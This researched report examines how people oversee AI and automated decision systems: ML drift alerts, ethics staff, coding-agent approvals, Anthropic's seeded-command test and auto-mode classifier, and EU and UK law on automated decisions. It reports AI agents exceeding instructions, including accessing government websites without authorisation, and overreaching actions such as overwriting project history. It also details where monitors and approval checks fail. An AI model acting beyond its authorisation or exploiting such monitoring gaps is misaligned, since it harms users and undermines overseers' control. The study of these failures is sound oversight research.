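For the lender, *F*₁(*x*) is the share of people in the training data with an income of *x* or less, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share among this month's applicants. If 30% of the people in the training data and 45% of this month's applicants have an income of £20,000 or less, the gap at that income is 0.15, so *D* is at least 0.15. The software raises an alert when *D* passes a limit that somebody has chosen.

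The alert goes to the engineer on call. At several of the companies, one engineer at a time was responsible for a model, usually for a week or two, and reported at the end of the shift on what had broken and how they had fixed it.

The lender has to wait six months to find out whether its predictions are right, so none of these checks can measure their accuracy. An engineer at a finance company said that feedback always came at least two weeks late, so a fault could be two weeks old before anyone suspected it. Another company paid freelancers to label about 20 cases each day. With a sample that small, the company could take weeks to notice a rise in errors.

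### Rolling back, retraining and patching

The quickest repair is often a rollback, in which engineers put an older or simpler model back into service while they look for the cause. Several of the engineers kept such a model ready. But a rollback helps only if the new model is at fault. Allegheny County's faulty database queries, for example, would have sent an older model the same wrong data.

Retraining on recent data can correct drift, and many companies do it automatically, at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None of the engineers described a scientific way of choosing the interval, and one called it "finger to the wind". Automatic retraining also changes the model without anyone deciding to change it. If the latest data are faulty, the new model learns from the faults.

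Engineers also write rules that correct a model's output. One model kept making mistakes with the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many ways. An engineer added a rule for the name because retraining would have meant relabelling the training data. A chatbot team blocked replies that mentioned a time, since the model might invent a shop's opening hours. These patches work quickly, but they accumulate. One engineer thought removing old ones was too risky, even after the model had improved, because something else might break.

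People have the most control over a model when a new version is released. Many of the companies released new versions to a small share of customers first and then to more, with an engineer approving each step. The engineer is in the loop during the release, but only on the loop once everyone has the new version. The test at each step was often commercial. At one company, the product team had to approve every change and wanted evidence that more people would subscribe, so a model that raised subscriptions could pass even if it treated some customers worse.

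### What alerts miss

Checks on incoming data catch some faults much better than others, as the lender's case illustrates.

| Fault | Example | Would checks on the inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data | Incomes arrive as zeros | Yes, quickly |
| New kinds of applicant | Many more students apply | Yes, though the predictions may still be good |
| Changed behaviour | Rents rise, and people on the same incomes miss more payments | No, the lender learns of it months later |
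| Coding error | Someone swaps two variables in the training code | Probably not |
| Unequal errors | The model is less accurate for one group | No, someone has to compare the groups |

The coding error is based on a real one. An engineer told Shankar and colleagues about two swapped variables that no test would have caught, because the model's accuracy in training was high. One of the engineer's coworkers happened to notice them while reading the code.

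A good average can also conceal unequal errors. Some of the companies committed to a minimum standard for a model, such as 95% accuracy. A model that is right 96% of the time for nine-tenths of customers and 86% of the time for the rest averages 95%, so it meets that standard.

Other faults do set off alerts, but nobody acts on them because so many alerts are false. If the lender runs 300 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, engineers will get about 1,100 false alarms a year. If the model really breaks five times, and each break sets off one alert, only about 1 alert in 220 is worth acting on. The lender could loosen its limits to get fewer alerts, but it would miss smaller faults. An engineer at a large company told Shankar and colleagues that nobody knows where to set such limits.

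Another engineer ignored most alerts, said that about 90% needed no immediate action, and remembered only one time in years when an alert had justified getting up at night. Experienced engineers still preferred to look through the alerts instead of silencing them, because they had learned which patterns meant trouble. New colleagues hadn't, and at one company they panicked during their first shifts. That company was building another model to hide the kinds of alerts that engineers had usually ignored. This would save time, but if engineers had been wrong to ignore one kind, the new model would keep hiding those alerts.

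Some teams get no alerts because they don't monitor their systems. In a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 23% said they didn't monitor their systems in use (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*). About three-quarters of those who did monitor had run into problems, compared with roughly half of those who didn't. Perhaps people start monitoring after something goes wrong, but some of those who don't monitor probably have problems they haven't noticed.

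Around 40% of the practitioners in Naveed and colleagues' study needed three days or more to find and fix a problem. A lender that decides 1,000 applications a day would make at least 3,000 decisions in that time. Many practitioners were interested in monitoring fairness, but few did it. The researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

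### Ethics staff and product managers

Engineers can usually roll back a model that has become less accurate. It is less clear who can stop one that works as intended but harms people. Many technology companies have hired staff to consider such harm. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff.

The ethics staff had mostly friendly colleagues but lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and often the money for work such as relabeling a flawed dataset. The ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One staff member rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offered to help it make a better product.

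Staff often failed to persuade their companies to make changes that threatened a launch date or a target. An intern at a company that depended on users' engagement had to look for proof that leaving its product alone would lose more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Another man left the company where he had started the ethics work. He had expected to have to tell a team to "pull the plug" just before a launch one day, and he would have had no protection if he did.

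The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to talk, often because of non-disclosure agreements, so the 25 who did talk may not be typical. Those 25 also mostly described launches. Stopping a model that is already running is probably harder, because by then customers and revenue depend on it.

Product managers know the consequences of a delay and have to answer for the product as a whole, which is a reason to leave the decision to them. But a manager whose promotion depends on a launch is badly placed to judge whether to postpone it. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

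### Models with many makers

Even a manager with full authority over a product may control only part of the model inside it. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) describe a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. Its model might begin as academic research, which other developers turn into a free, pre-trained model. An outside firm then trains it further on images from the plant's cameras, and the plant's staff may adapt it again.

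Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers at different points in AI supply chains. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software and thought the client who put the translations into use was ultimately responsible. He also assumed that any engineer who used his demo would know about bias.

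Each of these views is reasonable by itself. A toolmaker can't foresee every use, and a client knows more about its own users. But the client may assume that its supplier has tested for bias, and then nobody tests for it. The same can happen inside one organisation, as with the Dutch data scientists who seldom met the officers using their crime map.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that poor records along the supply chain make it difficult to find the party with the power to fix a fault. Widder and Nafus doubt that longer ethics checklists would help, because such checklists are written as if one engineer could see the whole chain. They would rather have engineers build working relationships with the people immediately before and after them in the chain.

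### Customers who can't inspect the model

The customer at the end of the supply chain often knows the least about a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation may be unaware of the risks in a system it has bought: suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not know about a risk themselves, and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers work together.

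If the lender had bought its model as an online service, it could still log the results, move its own cut-off or stop sending applications. It couldn't retrain the model, and it could go back to an old version only if the supplier still offered it. One practitioner in Naveed and colleagues' survey blamed poor results on this kind of dependence on outside language models.

The lender can at least check whether the model has changed. It could keep 500 old applications with known outcomes and run them through the service every week. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same application, a sudden change in 40 answers means the supplier has altered something. The lender could use the known outcomes to see whether the new answers are better, but only the supplier could explain why the answers changed.

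A customer has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can ask for notice of changes, time to keep using the old version, and the name of someone who can act on a reported fault. A small customer may not get any of this from a large supplier. Any customer also needs a way to work without the model, because being free to switch it off is little use once the staff who used to do the job have left.

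### A pause at OpenAI

A company that trains its own models can stop one without having to persuade a supplier. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. The pause applied to development, not to a product in use. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

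That same month OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised concerns. The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study rarely had that much influence. But the incidents at OpenAI were already public, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump, so the researchers may have had more support than usual. They also had no veto. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject them, and a board committee oversaw those decisions.

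OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an article about an earlier pause, describes rules from August under which monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour in training or evaluation. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the work. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed normally kept a model running until someone decided to act, whereas OpenAI's rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. This is safer, but it would be very expensive with 1,100 false alarms a year.

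A decision to stop a model also has to take effect. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that one alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. The company has since built a central system for its research work, which, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time a person or the monitoring software takes to reach that decision, which could be an hour under the August rules.

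OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models it offers to the public, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026). Taking these models down would be a harder decision than pausing research, because other companies have built services on them that would have to stop too.

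## How do people supervise AI agents at work?

An AI agent takes many actions in a row, so its supervisor has much more to check than a single score. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a fault in an online shop reads files, edits code and runs commands before it reports back. The programmer has to supervise all this while trying to get the job finished. Such work has quickly become common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

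### Before, during and after the task

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025, most of them the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, described four kinds of supervision:

- **Setting limits beforehand.** Developers list things the agent must never do, such as delete certain files, and keep a file of standing instructions. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others left the default settings alone.
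- **Planning together.** The developer and the agent draft a plan and split the job into small pieces before the agent changes anything.
- **Watching live.** The developer follows the agent's log as it works and stops it if it goes wrong.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** The developer reads the finished code, tests it and asks for corrections.

Developers rarely watched agents work live. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers had already cut the work into small pieces, which the agent finished quickly. Watching also had limited value because an agent's explanation of what it was doing could be wrong. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course didn't recover when corrected, so it was easier to stop it and start again. Developers noticed trouble through crude signs, such as a task taking unusually long, rather than by reading the log.

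This makes sense for a task that takes a minute. It is riskier when an agent works for an hour, because the agent can do much more before anyone looks. The researchers call for studies of longer tasks.

The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. This was hard because they hadn't written it, so they understood it less well than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked the agent to fix something, they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts.

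They therefore took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or skimmed the code for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge code in that language.

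Tests are good evidence that code is correct, but only for the cases they cover. The most common-sense shortcut, treating code as correct if it passed its tests, could therefore miss mistakes. Suppose a developer wants 10% off orders over £50, and the agent takes this to mean single items over £50. If the agent also writes the test and uses one £60 item, the code passes because both readings give the same answer. Testing an order of two £30 items would have exposed the mistake.

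Developers supervised agents more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code, not laziness. They may be right, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### Approving commands

Many agents also pause for a person's approval before they run a command or change a file. This lets the person supervise the work while it is happening. It also covers risks that a review of the finished code can miss, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

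People who review code carefully are often much less careful with agents' requests to take actions. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy use could explain this link, since heavy users may hear about more incidents and also have more requests to get through.

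The usual explanation is approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) had only 16 participants, 3 of whom said they read permission requests carefully, while 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make the requests go away. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired of being asked.

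Even an alert person may not be able to judge a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show the raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a list of proposed changes would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

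That study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request had given them too little information. A few reports involved both. Fixing only one of these problems would therefore leave many failures. The reports can't be used to measure how often approval works, since nobody files one when a user refuses a bad command.

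### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a much larger dataset, from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

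Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they keep supervising but shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. But the logs aren't enough to confirm it, because experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Few of the common reasons for interrupting had much to do with danger. The most common, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

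An interruption can also come too late. A user can stop an agent that starts rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but stopping it achieves little if it has already deleted a customer database that has no backup.

The agent sometimes stops to ask the user a question. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful, but they have the same weakness as the ones robotaxis send to remote staff, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

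In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The company suspects that many people approve commands by reflex. A high approval rate alone can't show this, though, because most commands are probably harmless. Users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. The difference between the two rates is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

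### Planting dangerous commands

Anthropic therefore ran a test with seeded errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did not run that command.

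Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 937. The company also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and those figures are enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
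| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check. They would also have been a poor backup, since they stopped only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would have had to answer every request.

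The testers also did worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many, because most testers were approving dangerous commands almost from the start.

The test probably exaggerates how badly people supervise agents in their own work. The testers weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer might be more alarmed by a command that would erase a month of her work, and would know better whether she had asked for it. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, which is worth more to customers if it can work for hours without stopping for permission.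 Even so, the gap is very large, and Wu and colleagues' independent survey also suggests that people often approve commands without close review.

### Replacing the person with an automatic check

On August 14, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it said it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Safe actions now go ahead without asking the user for approval. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

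Most commands, then, are no longer reviewed by a person. This could still be an improvement. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and 20 of them are dangerous. A person with the testers' catch rate would answer 10,000 requests and stop about 3 of the 20, while the automatic check would stop about 18. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 40 here. If the agent referred every block to a person, she would see about 58 commands, and she would have a much better reason to read them because nearly a third would be dangerous.

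The remaining two dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands in the test. How serious this is depends on what the agent can reach. Two bad commands in a copy of the project may take an afternoon to fix, while in a hospital's live records they could be disastrous.

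The check also did somewhat worse on real cases. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

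People have an advantage here because a user knows what she meant. Some of the 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so it can't be used to compare people with the check. It does show that people sometimes stop real mistakes. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and it gave similar advice when it made the check the default.

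The company's other comparison is weaker. It used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety software had flagged, and an AI model rated the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two methods. If people followed the company's advice and approved commands themselves when working on important systems, those sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm, even if people were as good as the automatic check at preventing it.

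### Plans, limits and finished work

If people are poor at approving single commands, organisations could instead ask them to approve the plan, limit what the agent can do and check the finished work. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

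Many users of AI coding agents decide what to do and leave much of how to do it to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

A user who approves an agent's plan can make one careful decision about something she understands, instead of many hurried ones. But this protects her only if the agent follows the plan, which many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied assumed without checking. A plan may also sound fine but leave important decisions to the agent, such as which files count as unused when the plan is to "remove unused files."

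Once in place, limits on what an agent can do don't depend on anyone's attention. For example, an agent without access to the customer database can't delete it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that were limited or easy to observe, or whose actions were easy to undo. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a design that let people allow an action only within a boundary, such as one folder. Participants granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design.

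People aren't necessarily good at writing limits for agents, however. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote rules about which consequences to allow, while others approved each action or relied on an AI model's review. The written rules stopped less overreach than either alternative, perhaps because it is hard to foresee what an agent might do, and a sensible rule can allow something nobody had thought of. Approval had problems too, since people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

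An agent can also stay within its limits and still do something the user didn't want. Salerno and colleagues recommend that designers distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. For example, an agent needs permission to send email in order to send the right message, but the same permission lets it send the wrong one.

Checking the finished work catches some of these mistakes, but misses effects that don't appear in it. A reviewer who reads perfect code can't tell that the agent copied a password to a public website while writing it. She would also have to check the log of the agent's actions, or prevent the agent from accessing the password.

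The best combination of limits, approvals and reviews depends on whether mistakes can be undone. When an agent edits code in a separate copy of a project, strict limits and a careful final review may be enough, since the developer can throw away a bad result. When an agent sends payments or messages, a review afterwards comes too late, so it makes sense to require a person's approval for those few actions and let the agent do the rest without it.

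### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's warning about fading skills to people who work with agents. Fewer approval requests wouldn't solve this, because judging a plan or a finished program also takes skill, much of which people learn by doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision could make the agents worse. Companies often train AI models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training on those approvals would reward such summaries, which make it even harder for users to spot problems. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't document a product in which it has happened. A company could guard against it by planting errors in the agents' work and checking whether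 users approve them before it trains on the approvals.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what agents may do alone, and reviews of whole batches of work instead of single steps. The two differ mainly over whether people will stay good enough at setting these limits and reviewing the work, and Mitchell and colleagues want employers to protect the necessary skills.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Some described what the company calls a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some engineers did tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

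Others were unconcerned. One admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if necessary. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will return to how it was, which they didn't expect. Some skills do stop being necessary. Few programmers today can manage a computer's memory by hand, and most don't need to. But supervisors still need to recognise a bad solution, even if they never have to write code themselves. The interviews only show what people believed about their skills, although studies of doctors suggest that skills can fade with AI use.

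The data in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* suggest that it helps to be an expert in the subject of the task, which isn't always programming. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a confirmed success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, the largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of software professionals' rate.

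So a supervisor may be able to lose some coding skill without doing much worse, as long as she still understands the problem. The gap between intermediate users and experts was also modest. But the study counted a session as a confirmed success if, for example, the tests passed or the user said she was happy. The accountant might be happy with a program that calculates correctly but leaves her clients' records open to anyone. An AI model also judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same conversation, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert.

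Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works. The difference is real, but people can adapt by changing how they supervise, as Claude Code's users did when they stopped approving each command. Whether they will also keep up their skills is less certain, because practice takes time now and helps only when an agent makes a mistake that nobody else would notice.

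### Agents outside programming

Most of this evidence comes from software, where supervision is unusually easy because a programmer can run the code, compare it with the old version and undo a change. Anthropic found that software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through its service for outside developers, with smaller shares in areas such as sales, finance and customer service. About 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, but this is an upper estimate because the model that classified them sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%).

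*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of other workplaces. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of people working on 86 other agents that were in use or on trial, both carried out between April and November 2025. The agents worked in 26 fields, including banking, healthcare and personnel.

These agents had much less freedom than many coding agents. About 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Teams often fixed the order of the steps in advance. One agent that helped clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. Another agent suggested fixes for faults in computer systems, but engineers had to make the repairs.

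Many of these teams therefore already relied on fixed plans, limits and checks of the agent's work. Pan and colleagues found that teams gave up some of their agents' abilities in return for more control. Many also started with their own employees as users, because mistakes inside the company did less harm and experts were nearby to correct them.

Of the 31 agent builders who answered a question about checking, 74% relied on people to judge whether the agent's work was correct. Respondents were recruited largely through the researchers' own networks and events for people who build agents. Because the researchers asked builders rather than the staff who did the checking, the figure shows that companies rely on people to catch mistakes but not how well this works. The limits on agents may also have loosened since 2025, as agents have become more capable.

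Some teams used people's time more efficiently. The insurance team had a second AI model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts checked the answers with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings. Like the British benefits department's control group, the random sample can reveal mistakes that the software didn't flag.

An expert may still have little to check an answer against. A programmer can often find out within minutes that code doesn't work, but the insurance team got its feedback from financial losses and delays in patients' treatment. By the time an insurer refuses a badly prepared request, the agent may have prepared hundreds more in the same way. A clinic that uses such an agent needs planted errors and second reviews more than a software company does, but will probably have fewer people who know how to set them up.

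## What does the law count as human involvement?

An organisation that says a person checks its system's decisions may be making a legal claim as well as a practical one. European and British data protection law and a New York City law on hiring exempt organisations from some or all of their requirements if there is enough human involvement. This gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight.

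### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A website that automatically refuses someone credit is one example. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, treats this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Organisations can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

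A ban on "solely" automated decisions would be very easy to avoid if "solely" were read literally. If a company makes 100,000 significant decisions a year, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, while having someone click "approve" after five seconds would take about 140. If the click were enough, the company could avoid the ban in less than 1% of the time real review would take. Green warns that such laws may therefore encourage companies to add superficial human involvement. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions.

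European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Green finds three requirements in the policies that use the word "meaningful": the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the system works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. But none of those policies sets a standard for deciding whether a reviewer meets these requirements, which has left that decision to the courts.

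### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

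The CJEU disagreed. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to give OQ a useful explanation. SCHUFA could refuse because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

An organisation therefore can't always make a decision human by putting an employee at the end of the process. But the ruling depends on how lenders use the score, because the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case also involved a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when an organisation calculates a score for its own staff to use.

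The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a lender relies on a score. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. The first would have refused 90 of them anyway because their incomes were too low, so the score changed 8 decisions. The second would have refused only 20 without the score, so it changed 78. To decide whether a score plays a determining role, a court should ask what would have happened to the same applicants without it.

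### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers more directly. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts besides the software's information.

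On paper, this process had a human in the loop and a second person as a safeguard. A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the appeal court overturned that part of the ruling, according to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers. For three of the four drivers, the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown how its staff influenced the decision or made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. It also saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. The court concluded that the reviewers' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the cases.

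The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible.

It was sensible to look for an interview, since a driver can explain a suspicious detour in a way that the software's data can't. But an interview is only indirect evidence of a real review. An employee could listen to the driver and then follow the software anyway. A careful employee could also clear many drivers by studying their trips, without calling any of them. The court had no seeded errors or second reviews to go by, only what Uber could document, so a company that keeps better records of equally poor reviews might do better in court.

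In a parallel case in 2021, the lower court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal court also ordered Ola to give drivers meaningful information about its "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, which it used to allocate work. The appeal court rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding information.

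The drivers won but didn't immediately get an explanation. In October 2023 a court found that Uber still hadn't been open enough about the automated dismissal of two of them. By then, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023), Uber owed €584,000 in penalties at €4,000 a day, equivalent to 146 days of delay.

### A fine for having nobody there

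In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over other account closures between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

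Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent account closures. Uber says fraud suspensions were usually brief and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the fine stands, it will confirm that even a temporary block can be significant enough for Article 22, because a blocked driver earns nothing through the app. Companies won't learn much from it about how good a human review has to be, since the regulator found that there was none.

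A Dutch foundation, WIE International, is now suing Uber over how its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. It argues that these are also banned automated decisions and that none of the exceptions to Article 22 apply. No company could have an employee carefully review the price of every ride, so if the court agrees that Article 22 covers these decisions, the case may depend on whether one of the exceptions applies.

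### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

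The UK regulator took a similar view under the old law. In 2020 guidance that Green quotes, it warned that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The Act writes that idea into law, but it doesn't specify how long an employer's or welfare office's reviewer needs, or how many errors she should catch.

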